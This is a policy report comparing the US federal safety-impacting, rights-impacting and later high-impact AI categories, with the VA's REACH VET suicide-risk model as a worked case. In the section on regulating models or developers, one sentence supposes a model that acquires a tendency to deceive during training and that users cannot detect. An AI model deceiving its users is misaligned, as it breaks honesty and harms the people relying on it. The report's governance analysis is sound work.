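# Safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI: the US categories, risk tiers elsewhere, and the prospects for international agreement

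## What the categories are and what agreement on them would mean

Safety-impacting AI and rights-impacting AI are two categories that the US government created in March 2024 for its own agencies' use of artificial intelligence. Roughly, safety-impacting AI could injure people or damage the environment or the infrastructure they depend on. Rights-impacting AI helps make decisions about a particular person, such as whether she gets a loan, a job or bail. In April 2025 a new administration merged the two into a single category, high-impact AI. Other governments also categorize AI. The European Union's AI Act grades systems by risk, and some US states have laws about automated decisions or the most powerful models. An AI system can fall into one of these categories and none of the others.

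A rule can apply to the use of AI, to the model, or to the developer that builds it, and each choice covers different cases. These cases include a federal power agency that uses a model to help run its grid, a landlord who buys a model that scores prospective tenants, and a company that trains a large general-purpose model and sells access to it with no specific use in mind.

### Use, model or developer

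The 2024 US categories depend on how AI is used. They come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for how federal agencies operate. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists control of an electrical grid's safety-critical functions among the uses presumed to affect safety, and "screening tenants" among those presumed to affect rights. Under the memorandum, no system is too simple to count, so a small scoring model trained on old tenancy records qualifies just as a very large one would.

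A use-based rule cannot apply to a general-purpose model until a customer finds a use for it, and the duties then fall on the customer. This is a problem if the model was already dangerous. A tendency to deceive, for instance, would probably arise while the developer was training the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that users could do little to detect such a tendency and might themselves be the victims.

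Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that rules about uses cover too much. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments for AI decisions with a material effect on someone's access to a job or a service, and it counted the small choices leading to a decision as decisions too. Under that wording, a firm that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, because the algorithm "decides" who sees the advertisement. This is a good argument against a loose definition of "decision", but a weaker one against use-based rules in general, since a drafter can tighten the definition. OMB did so by covering AI only where its output is a "principal basis" for the agency's decision.

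Rules about models cover the general-purpose model but mostly miss the other two. The EU AI Act attaches some duties to models themselves, and its threshold for extra scrutiny, 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, is far more than a tenant-scoring tool needs. Caputo (2025) explains that such rules are attractive because they put the burden on the large companies best able to carry it rather than on users. But some dangers don't come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable autonomous agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology and a much weaker model that does. Each might be tolerable alone but not in combination. Rules about models also wouldn't address a company that let a foreign government steal its algorithmic secrets or failed to notice a saboteur on its staff.

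So they propose to regulate the developer. Their sample wording covers a company if it spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties could then cover its security, its staff vetting and its private use of its own models. They expect the list of frontier companies to change more slowly than the models do, so legislators would not have to revise the threshold constantly.

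A spending test would miss a small firm that reached dangerous capabilities cheaply, and it would miss whoever sold the landlord his scoring tool. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept the second omission, since they set narrow systems aside and offer their scheme only for frontier models, meaning general-purpose models among the most capable of their time.

A legislature can use all of these at once. If the landlord replaced his scoring tool with a general-purpose chatbot and asked it to rank the applicants, a rule about uses would bind him, and a rule about models or developers would bind the company behind the chatbot. Of the two, only the landlord can check whether the rankings are fair to his applicants, and only the company can check whether the model deceives people.

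### Why regulators sort AI at all

The main reason is the work an agency must do for a high-impact system. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memorandum behind the merged category, requires the agency to test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help build the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the remaining risk. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, arrange human oversight, offer affected people an appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from the public. If it can't meet these minimum practices, it must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

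All this is reasonable for a model that could cause a blackout across a county, but unreasonable for one that sorts office mail. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the change makes the same distinction in the work of chief AI officers, who are to promote the adoption of lower-risk AI and mitigate the risks of higher-impact AI.

Regulators used thresholds long before AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives several examples. US labour law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue from certain record-keeping, while the Federal Reserve gives extra attention to banks with $250 billion or more in assets. The report advises choosing a measure that fits the purpose. A government that wants to protect start-ups should look at headcount or revenue. One that fears criminal misuse of a model should test the model for the relevant skill, and one that fears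 disruption across society should count users.

Timing complicates that advice. A developer can estimate training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training) before training starts, but test results require a model to test, and effects on the public appear even later. A government that waits for the best measure of harm therefore cannot impose duties early.

Sorting also gives everyone a reason to place their systems in the category with fewer requirements. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, advised other agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is mostly not high-impact, so long as an official independently reviews and adopts the output. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the agency was trying to reassure "overly cautious"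 colleagues. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still be exempt from the safeguards.

### Who has to obey

OMB issued each memorandum under a president's executive order. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and OMB issued M-24-10 on 28 March 2024. According to the law firm Linklaters, Biden's order also imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January. OMB issued the replacement memorandum, M-25-21, on 3 April. The two original categories had lasted a year and six days, and Congress did not vote on creating or ending them.

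Both memoranda bind federal agencies, including the military departments, government corporations and independent regulators. Neither covers AI that is part of a national security system. Those systems have their own policies, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported a new presidential directive for them in June 2026. Under the 2025 memorandum, intelligence agencies need not follow the minimum practices, though OMB encourages them to do so. The Defense Department must follow the practices but need not publish an inventory of its individual AI uses.

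The agencies bound by these rules may not fully comply. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, cites a 2023 study whose researchers could verify fewer than 40 per cent of the actions that key federal AI policies had required. Nearly half of agencies had failed to publish a required inventory.

The memoranda change nothing for the private landlord, because the 2025 text "governs only agencies' own use of AI" and creates no rights or obligations for the public. His model would matter to OMB only if a federal agency used it, say to decide who gets public housing. The memoranda affect companies when they sell to the government. OMB has separate guidance on buying AI, M-25-22, which, as the trade publication MeriTalk notes, replaced a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject. A later memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025),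 gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies so that contracts for large language models include terms on those principles. It lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Langevin argues that the federal categories also have a less direct influence, as a signal to contractors and to state and local governments about which uses need the most care.

The EU AI Act and the state laws bind companies directly. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect, would have covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in decisions about housing, jobs, medical care and other services. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that covers automated tools when they "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers.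 The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

So far, the binding US rules for developers of the largest models are state laws. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, counts three states that require safety frameworks for frontier AI. Bullis (2026) reports that members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the government early access to new models, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stresses that the arrangement is voluntary and that the order expressly disclaims any licensing regime. The government may be stricter in practice than the order suggests. ARI, which wants more predictable rules, asserts that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases" on unspecified criteria.

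### Five steps of convergence

People who call for international agreement on AI categories can mean very different things. Convergence, the movement of national rules towards each other, has five steps in this report, ordered from least to most demanding.

1. Shared words. Governments describe the problem in the same terms, as the European Union and 28 countries, the United States among them, did in 2023 when they signed the Bletchley Declaration, with its mention of "classifications and categorisations of risk".
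2. Shared coverage. The same systems fall under the same term, so that a tenant-scoring model that counts as high-risk in Brussels also counts in Denver.
3. Equivalent duties. Both places then require much the same of it, for example an impact assessment of similar depth before anyone uses it.
4. Mutual acceptance of assessments. The vendor pays for one assessment, and regulators in both places accept the result.
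5. Binding commitments. A treaty obliges each government to keep the category and its duties, so that a new administration cannot drop them by memorandum.

The early steps do not lead reliably to the later ones. South Korean law uses the same phrase as OMB, "high-impact AI", but defines it separately. Colorado's 2024 act followed the European model in regulating "high-risk artificial intelligence systems", but Goodwin (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, notes that it had a narrower conception of risk. The repeal then removed the phrase from Colorado law. US states also differ from one another. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's new law, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the two as having "vastly different thresholds". Governments could also skip a step, since a regulator can accept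 a foreign test report without adopting the foreign label.

### The positions and where they part

Supporters of two categories hold that physical danger and unfair treatment are different harms that need different safeguards. Those who prefer a single category think one test for consequential decisions is simpler to apply and loses little. The European position is that law should grade AI by risk, banning the riskiest uses and imposing few or no duties on the least risky. Others would assess each system individually, and some want no general category, leaving AI to existing regulators and courts. A last group would focus regulation on the most powerful models, or the companies that make them, regardless of how the models are used.

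Much of the disagreement is about four questions that evidence can help answer. Does the wording of a test, such as "principal basis" or "materially influence", determine which systems are covered, or do officials reach the answer they want under any wording? Can a threshold number of operations or dollars identify the most powerful systems? Do national lists overlap enough for engineers to write common technical standards? And will governments agree on a definition of the most powerful systems when the companies that build them are concentrated in a few countries?

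## The case for two categories: safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI

The argument for separating safety from rights is that people need different protection from each kind of harm. Engineers can test the software that opens a dam's spillway gates, estimate how often it will fail and add a manual override. A right of appeal would not protect people downstream if the software failed, but an applicant whom a screening tool rejects for public housing may well need one. The tool could be accurate on average and still have matched her to a stranger's eviction record. She is probably the only person who would spot the mistake, so the agency needs to tell her about the decision and give her a way to contest it.

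OMB's March 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, fits this argument. It required nine minimum practices for AI in either category and six more for rights-impacting AI only. Those six mostly concern how an agency treats the people its decisions affect.

### The two definitions

| | Safety-impacting AI | Rights-impacting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI's output | It "produces an action" or is a principal basis for a decision | It is a principal basis for a decision or action |
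| Whom the decision concerns | Anyone or no one in particular | A specific individual or entity |
| Effect required | The potential for a significant impact on safety | A legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect |
| What is at stake | Human life and well-being, including mental health; the environment; critical infrastructure, including voting systems; strategic assets, including classified information | Civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; equal opportunities, for example in housing, credit and jobs; access to critical government services |

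The phrase "produces an action" covers automatic systems, such as a dam controller that may open a gate without its output informing anyone's decision. Because the definition also includes the word "potential", a controller that has run for years without an accident is still safety-impacting.

The rights-impacting definition requires a decision about a specific individual or entity. This requirement fits the duties attached to the category, since an agency can only notify people it can identify. The word "entity" extends the definition to organizations, so it would also cover a small firm that lost a federal loan because of a credit model.

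### The presumption lists

An agency had to check every current or planned use of AI against these definitions. To make that easier, OMB attached two lists of 14 entries each and presumed that AI used for a listed purpose was safety-impacting or rights-impacting. The safety list includes nuclear reactors, self-driving vehicles, workplace robots and decisions to summon first responders. The rights list includes bail decisions, emotion detection, catching students who cheat and recommendations about child custody.

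The lists use a looser test than the definitions, covering AI that an agency uses to "control or significantly influence" an outcome even if the output is not a principal basis for it. Suppose a housing official reads a tenant-screening score alongside references and an interview. The score might significantly influence her decision without being a principal basis for it. Because tenant screening is on the list, the agency would have to follow all fifteen practices unless its chief AI officer documented why the definition didn't fit. If the same score served an unlisted purpose, the agency could conclude that the definition didn't fit without having to file an exemption.

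The line between the lists is sometimes hard to follow. Detecting gunshots for law enforcement is on the rights list, while detecting dangerous weapons is on the safety list. Enforcing sanctions is only on the safety list, though a sanctions penalty usually falls on a specific person or company. These placements weren't final, since an agency still had to apply both definitions, but an official in a hurry would probably check only the lists.

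One entry appears word for word on both lists. It covers medical devices, diagnosis and treatment, health insurance underwriting, assessing suicide risk, and flagging patients for intervention.

Some people wanted a different structure. In *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024), its response to comments on the draft memorandum, OMB rejected both an exhaustive list and risk tiers like the EU's. It thought that no list could keep up with everything the federal government does, and that the risk of a use depends heavily on context. For example, an agency might use the same text-summarizing system on news articles or on veterans' applications for benefits, and would need very different tests for each. OMB called its own method "more streamlined" than tiers but did not explain much further.

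### REACH VET: a system under both headings

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used a model called REACH VET since 2017 to find patients at high risk of suicide. According to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI suicide prevention tools aren’t meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025), the model scans health records to identify veterans in the top 0.1 per cent of risk. A coordinator at each VA medical facility sees their names on a dashboard and works with clinicians to contact them, offer help and write safety plans, though the veterans are free to decline.

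REACH VET easily meets the memorandum's definition of AI, which includes machine learning but excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It also falls within the medical entry on both lists. The remaining question is whether it meets the definition of either safety-impacting or rights-impacting AI.

Whether the REACH VET model falls into either category depends first on whether its output is a principal basis for a decision. *The Veterans Health Administration REACH VET Program*, a journal article, reports that VA policy requires a provider to evaluate the care of every veteran in the top tier and contact them. On this account, the score alone determines who is contacted. Evan Carey, acting director of VA's National Artificial Intelligence Institute, described slightly more discretion to Congress in 2025. Nextgov/FCW quoted him as saying that a staff member reaches out or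 "first reviews the information and decides if outreach is necessary". Even then, the score determines whose information is reviewed, so it still seems to be at least a principal basis for the decision.

VA's suicide-prevention model fits the safety definition fairly easily, because whether VA contacts a suicidal patient could affect whether the patient lives. It fits the rights definition less obviously, since VA is offering care rather than taking something away. But that definition includes privacy and access to healthcare, and the model processes the medical records of people who never asked for an assessment and helps ration clinicians' attention. Government Executive's *VA’s AI model to prevent suicides is a 'game changer,' official says* (2024) reported that Representative Matt Rosendale, who chaired a House subcommittee on VA technology, worried in January 2024 that such tools "could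 lead to a violation of veterans' rights". In December 2024, VA included all its suicide-prevention tools among its covered uses.

### The nine common practices

An agency had to complete the first three of these before using AI in either category and keep up the other six for as long as it used the AI.

1. Write an impact assessment that covers the AI's purpose and expected benefit, its risks, and the quality of its data. If the benefits don't meaningfully outweigh the risks, don't use it.
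2. Test the AI in conditions as close as possible to those of real use.
3. Have an office that didn't help to develop the AI review the assessment and the test results.
4. Monitor the AI for declining performance and for changes in its effect on rights and safety.
5. Review the risks at least once a year and after any significant modification, with fresh testing each time.
6. Reduce any new risks, and stop using the AI if they remain unacceptable.
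7. Train the operators to interpret the output and to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too much.
8. Identify the actions that the AI may not take without extra human oversight, and provide a fail-safe where nobody could intervene in time.
9. Describe the AI in plain language in the public use case inventory, and give reasonable notice to people who deal with a service that relies on it.

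These practices suit a dam controller well. Its engineers could simulate floods and sensor failures before installation, then repeat the tests each year. OMB recognized, in a footnote to the eighth practice, that a safety mechanism may have to act before any person could approve the action, in which case the agency has to arrange human oversight in advance.

They also make sense for REACH VET. The impact assessment called for measurable benefits where possible, and VA has some evidence of them. The journal article associates identification by the model with a 5 per cent reduction in the probability of a documented suicide attempt. A 2021 report in a JAMA journal, summarized by Government Executive (2025), associated the programme with more safety plans and fewer inpatient mental health admissions. These associations don't fully establish that the model caused the improvement, but they are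 more evidence than many agencies could show for their software.

The assessment would also have to address a gap in the data. VA told Nextgov/FCW that about 60 per cent of veterans who died by suicide had received no care from its health service in the previous two years. Testing the model on patient records would not help it find them. Training also matters, because a coordinator who relied too much on the dashboard might overlook a patient whose name wasn't on it. VA has other ways to find people at risk, and GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, describes REACH VET as a complement to them.

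### The six practices for rights

Rights-impacting AI needed six more practices, of which an agency had to carry out the first two before using it.

1. Check whether the AI relies on protected characteristics such as race, or on proxies for them, and whether it performs significantly worse for some groups. Mitigate any disparity that leads to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias.
2. Consult affected communities and seek feedback from the public.
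3. Keep monitoring for discrimination after deployment.
4. Notify people when use of the AI results in an adverse decision about them, and tell them how to contact the agency and, where they can, appeal.
5. Where practicable, give anyone who contests the result timely consideration by a human and a possible remedy.
6. Where practicable, let people opt out of the AI and have a human handle their case.

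Before adopting a tenant-screening tool, for example, an agency would compare its error rates across racial groups. The applicant with the wrong eviction record would get a notice of the adverse decision and could ask a human to look at the record. The memorandum told agencies to obey existing duties to explain their decisions and described what a good explanation would contain, but it created no new duty to give one. A notice that omits the reason might leave the applicant unsure why the decision was made, so on this point the rules provide less protection than the argument for them calls for.

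Some items on the list suit REACH VET better than others. The discrimination check is clearly important. The nonprofit newsroom The Fuller Project's 2024 investigation, *Artificial Intelligence*, found that the model's 61 variables favoured white men and ignored survivors of sexual violence. Government Executive (2024) reports that Disabled American Veterans, a nonprofit, had already criticized the model for leaving out military sexual trauma, which one in three women and one in 50 men have disclosed to their VA clinicians. Favouring white men could be statistically sound if they are at higher risk overall, but the model could still miss many women who need help.

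In 2025, VA released a revised model, REACH VET 2.0, which includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as variables. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a model that developers built with 650 predictors from the records of more than 7 million veterans, and reports "equitable performance across demographic groups". The fact that outside critics raised the problem gives some support to the consultation practice, although they did so without a formal consultation.

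Notice of an adverse decision doesn't work nearly as well. A veteran who gets a call has hardly suffered an adverse decision. One whom the model wrongly ranks below the cut-off misses that call but won't be told. OMB's memorandum includes cases where an AI "silently declines to take an action" in its definition of risk. But the notice practice doesn't clearly extend to them, and it's not obvious how it could unless VA wrote to every patient the model hadn't flagged.

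The opt-out has a similar problem. A veteran can decline the call, but only after the model has processed her records. VA's AI note-taker for appointments is much easier to refuse. A VA spokesman told Military Times (*VA uses hundreds of AI systems*, 2026) that providers explain the tool at the start of a visit and will switch it off at any time if the patient asks. But people can only refuse AI they know about, and Military Times found that veterans' awareness of when VA uses AI varied.

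### Determinations, extensions and waivers

An agency that didn't want to follow the practices could seek one of three exemptions. In a determination, the chief AI officer found that a system on a presumption list didn't meet the definition of that category, so the category's practices no longer applied. A waiver kept the system in its category but excused the agency from applying one or more practices to it. The chief AI officer could grant a waiver only if following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer could also waive the opt-out practice on other grounds, such as evidence that the human alternative would be less fair.

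Only the chief AI officer could make these decisions, and the officer could not delegate them. Each decision required a written risk assessment specific to the system and its context. The agency had to report each decision to OMB within 30 days but did not need OMB's approval.

An extension, by contrast, had to come from OMB. Agencies had to implement the practices by 1 December 2024, but an agency that could not feasibly do so for a particular use could ask for up to one more year, with no renewals. OMB rescinded the memorandum in the 2025 merger, about eight months before a full extension would have ended.

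Charles Worthington, the official in charge at VA, would have struggled to justify a determination that REACH VET matched neither definition. He could more easily have defended a determination that it was only safety-impacting, which would have exempted it from all six rights practices. He might also have waived the opt-out on the grounds that letting patients leave the scan would put more lives at risk.

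Worthington was hardly a neutral judge, though, because the memorandum made the same officers responsible for promoting AI and for deciding when to exempt it from safeguards. He told a House hearing in 2025 that REACH VET had identified more than 130,000 veterans at elevated risk and reduced suicide attempts, which may well be true. Some commenters on the draft thought the dual role gave the officers too much discretion, and a few wanted to abolish waivers entirely. OMB responded by requiring the officers to recertify each waiver annually and publish a summary of the justification. Some departments were cautious, at least at first. The Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) reported no waivers and no present intention to issue any.

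### Where the split came from

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. Its nonbinding principles include safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. OMB cited the Blueprint as a source of additional good practice for agencies, along with the risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but the six rights practices made much of the Blueprint's content compulsory.

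Notice and appeal are far older than AI. The Constitution's guarantee of due process can require both when the government takes something away from a person. Some commenters feared that an agency that waived the memorandum's notice practice would think it had also waived its constitutional duty. OMB replied that the practices supplemented existing law and did not replace it.

OMB published its draft on 1 November 2023, received 208 submissions in about a month, and made substantial changes.

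| | Draft, November 2023 | Final text, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the output, rights | "A basis" for a decision or action | A "principal basis" |
| Role of the output, safety | No test of its role | It produces an action or is a principal basis for a decision |
| Whose rights | An individual's or a community's | A specific individual's or entity's |
| Test for listed uses | "Control or meaningfully influence" | "Control or significantly influence" |
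| Medical entry | Rights list only | Both lists |
| Notice to individuals | When AI meaningfully influences a decision about them | When AI results in an adverse decision about them |
| Explanations | "Strongly encouraged" | Required only where an existing duty applies |
| Deadline for the practices | 1 August 2024 | 1 December 2024 |

Most of these changes narrowed the rules. Commenters had complained that the draft definitions could cover innocuous uses, and they had a point about the safety definition. Under the draft, any AI with the potential to "meaningfully impact" safety counted as safety-impacting, even if officials barely looked at its output.

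Dropping the word "community" is harder to defend. A model that forecasts crime by neighbourhood may lead police to send more officers to a district, even though its output isn't about any specific resident. In the final memorandum, OMB kept crime forecasting on the list of uses presumed to be rights-impacting. But a chief AI officer who wanted an exemption could cite the final definition to argue that the forecast concerned no specific individual. That argument would have been much weaker under the draft's wording.

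OMB also expanded each list from 11 entries to 14 and increased the common practices from eight to nine by separating technical monitoring from periodic human review. It refused to ban any use, although commenters had proposed bans on predictive policing and emotion recognition.

### Systems that are both

A system as ordinary as a hospital risk score can belong in both categories, so it is fair to ask why OMB needed two. The overlap caused few administrative problems. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) had agencies mark each use as rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither. Nine practices applied to both categories, and six more applied only to rights-impacting uses. A system in both categories therefore had the same fifteen duties as one that was only rights-impacting, and agencies never had to choose between conflicting rules.

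Supporters of the split face a different problem, because no practice applied to safety-impacting AI alone. The fail-safe comes closest, but OMB required it for both categories. The main effect of a separate safety category was therefore to exempt some systems from the six rights practices. OMB could have achieved much the same result with a single category and a few qualifications, such as requiring notice only "where an individual is affected". The opt-out and human review practices already had similar qualifications.

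The best reply is that a category settles in advance whether notice is due. If notice is due only where appropriate, each agency decides when it is appropriate, and has an interest in deciding that it isn't. An agency with a tenant-screening tool on the rights list had to give notice of adverse decisions unless its chief AI officer signed a public exemption. This requirement helps the applicant without disadvantaging the dam operator.

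The reply works for notice, appeal and opt-out, which all need an identifiable person, but not for discrimination testing. When REACH VET missed women at risk, the same failure was both unfair and physically dangerous, and VA had to test for it only because OMB had put medical uses on both lists. Self-driving vehicles were only on the safety list. If a federal vehicle had detected dark-skinned pedestrians less reliably than others, the failure would not have involved a decision about a specific individual, so the agency could reasonably have concluded that the rights practices didn't apply. It would still have had to document in the impact assessment how representative its data were, but not to measure whether the vehicle was more dangerous to some people than to others. OMB could have closed this gap and kept its two categories by adding the discrimination test to the nine practices required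 for both.

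## The case for a single category: high-impact AI and consequential decisions

Supporters of a single category argue that safeguards should depend on how much a decision matters. If someone could lose her health, job or home because of an AI output, they say, the agency should test the system and make an official answerable for it. They see little benefit in first deciding whether the output threatens her safety or her rights. OMB took this approach on 3 April 2025, when M-25-21 replaced the two categories with high-impact AI.

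When OMB merged the categories, it also dropped some required safeguards, added others and let more officials decide which systems count as high-impact. A government could merge the categories without making these other changes, so the merger should be judged separately from them.

### Six kinds of effect

In OMB's 2025 definition, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six things.

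| 2025: an effect on | Nearest wording in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1. An individual's or entity's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy | Rights-impacting: the same, with examples such as voting and freedom of speech |
| 2. Access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes | Rights-impacting: "equitable access" to much the same things |
| 3. Access to critical government resources or services | Rights-impacting: the same, with examples such as healthcare |
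| 4. Human health and safety | Safety-impacting: human life or well-being, including mental health and harassment |
| 5. Critical infrastructure or public safety | Safety-impacting: critical infrastructure, including voting systems |
| 6. Strategic assets or resources | Safety-impacting: the same |
| No equivalent | Safety-impacting: climate or environment |

The environment is the only heading that OMB removed completely. A system that controls a federal plant's emissions is still high-impact if its decisions significantly affect people's health. If the most serious harm it could cause is killing fish in a river, the agency would struggle to fit it under any of the six headings. OMB also removed industrial emissions and industrial waste from the list of presumed uses, but kept hazardous chemicals.

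Another edit widened the category. The decision no longer has to concern "a specific individual or entity", only to affect an individual's or entity's rights. This makes a crime forecast for a whole neighbourhood harder to exempt, because more police on a street can affect residents' rights even if the forecast names none of them.

On the safety side, the old wording was clearer, because it included the phrase "produces an action" and the word "potential", which OMB has dropped. Someone might now argue that a dam controller with a perfect record is not high-impact because it has never had a significant effect on anyone's safety. OMB almost certainly did not intend this reading, since its own overview describes high-impact AI as AI that "could have significant impacts when deployed".

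No later memorandum or statute appears to have changed the definition. Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), quotes the definition in full in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) and tells agencies to follow M-25-21 wherever his advice conflicts with it. OMB's later memorandum on language models requires more documents from vendors, for example on how they trained a model and reduced its risks (GovCIO Media, *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*), but it does not change the high-impact category.

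### Fifteen presumed uses

M-25-21 has one list of fifteen uses presumed to be high-impact, where the 2024 memorandum had two lists of fourteen each. The first eight entries in the new list come from the safety list, and the other seven come mostly from the rights list.

| Mainly from the safety list | Mainly from the rights list |
|---|---|
| Safety-critical functions of infrastructure, emergency services, food safety and traffic control | Blocking or limiting protected speech |
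| Movements of robots, vehicles and industrial equipment that could seriously injure people | Law enforcement, including crime forecasts, identifying suspects and bail |
| Attack or active defence that could seriously injure people | Risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay |
| Hazardous chemicals and biological agents | Picking people out by biometrics in public spaces |
| Design, construction or testing of things that would be dangerous if they failed | Federal services and benefits, including loans and public housing |
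| Medical devices, diagnosis, patient risk assessment, treatment and health insurance | Terms and conditions of federal employment |
| Access to government facilities and their security | Translation that is legally binding or directly informs a decision |
| Sanctions, trade restrictions and export controls | |

Merging the lists removed some odd placements. Gunshot detection used to be on the rights list and weapons detection on the safety list. Both now fall under a single law enforcement item, "detection of weapons or violent activity."

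The new list of uses presumed to be high-impact leaves out some uses from the earlier lists. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes the removal of election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent. Emotion detection, child custody recommendations and software that detects student cheating were also removed. An agency must still check these uses against the definition of high-impact AI, and a custody recommendation would very likely meet it. But an agency that decides a use falls outside the definition no longer has to overcome a presumption.

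A bigger change is in the test for inclusion on the list. The 2024 lists covered AI that an agency used to "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The 2025 list covers AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, which is already half of the definition of high-impact AI. The only remaining presumption is that the decision has a significant effect, and few people would deny that a bail decision does.

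This could remove the presumption for the housing official who reads a screening score alongside references and an interview. Read literally, the 2025 list covers her score only if it is a principal basis for her decision, so the agency could leave it out and file nothing. Kupor reads the memorandum more strictly. He treats résumé screening as presumed high-impact because its output "may serve" as a principal basis, and he wants a written record from any agency that concludes it doesn't. I think his reading is better only if the presumption is supposed to have any effect.

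### From fifteen practices to seven

M-25-21 has seven practices in place of the earlier fifteen, and all seven apply to every high-impact system.

| 2024 practice | What OMB did with it in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Kept, with a cost analysis and a signed acceptance of risk |
| Testing before use | Kept |
| Independent review | Kept, as part of the impact assessment |
| Monitoring, and mitigation of new risks | Kept, as one practice |
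| Human review at least once a year | Now "periodic", where feasible |
| Operator training | Kept |
| Human oversight and a fail-safe | Kept, with the fail-safe required "when practicable" |
| Public inventory, and notice to people who deal with the service | Inventory kept, notice dropped |
| Tests for discrimination, with mitigation and monitoring | Reduced to an account of civil rights impacts and planned mitigation, plus general monitoring |
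| Consultation with affected communities | Reduced to a way for users and the public to send feedback, where appropriate |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Dropped |
| Human review and remedy | Kept, "when appropriate" |
| Opt-out | Dropped, except in pilots |

OMB has weakened the discrimination rules but not removed them. An agency must describe any data it holds on protected classes, document the possible effects on civil rights and monitor for breaches of civil rights law. If monitoring turns up a problem, the agency must apply "appropriate mitigations". But OMB no longer requires it to measure whether the system works worse for some groups than for others, or to correct harmful bias that is lawful.

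REACH VET, VA's suicide-risk model, is still covered under the 2025 rules because patient risk assessment is on the list. The 2024 rules required VA to check whether the model missed more women than men. VA could now describe the data, note a possible effect on women and deploy the model without that comparison.

Losing notice also weakens the appeal that OMB kept. The housing applicant with the wrong eviction record can ask for a human review, but she may not know that software was involved or that she should ask what record it used. Other laws may still entitle her to an explanation. In federal hiring, for instance, Kupor reminds agencies that rejected applicants keep their existing routes to reconsideration, but adds that his memo creates no new ones.

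The change also left agencies for a year with no deadline in force for either the old practices or the new ones. OMB rescinded the 2024 practices four months after they became compulsory and gave agencies 365 days to document the new ones, which makes the deadline 3 April 2026 (Brookings gives 15 April).

### Signatures, pilots and exemptions

The signed acceptance of risk is a substantive addition to the 2024 rules, which let an agency complete its assessment without anyone signing it. Now the independent reviewer's concerns go to a named official, who must sign before the system is deployed. If REACH VET overlooked a group of patients and the reviewer had warned of it, investigators would know which official had accepted the risk.

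But the signature partly replaces a 2024 OMB rule that agencies should not use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. M-25-21 does not include that comparison in its assessment and has only a general instruction to stop using AI when proper mitigation is impossible. It also encourages agencies to let the officials accountable for a programme's results accept the risk, and these officials understand the system best but also want it to succeed.

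Pilots are now exempt from the practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. The agency must still let people who deal with the AI opt in and out when possible, and apply the practices where practicable. OMB doesn't say how small or short a pilot has to be. A six-week trial at one clinic clearly qualifies, but a year-long trial in a large region might too. The 2024 memorandum encouraged pilots as a final stage of testing but gave them no general exemption.

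OMB also changed who can decide that a use presumed to be high-impact isn't. Previously, only the chief AI officer could. Now "an appropriate agency official" can do so by sending the chief AI officer written documentation. The chief AI officer can overrule the decision at any time and must give it to OMB on request, although a summary at the back of the memorandum also lists these decisions among the things agencies report to OMB directly. Agencies must still publish a summary of each decision.

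This makes sense for a department with hundreds of AI systems, because its chief AI officer can't study them all. It also means the manager who bought a screening tool may be the one who decides that the safeguards don't apply to it.

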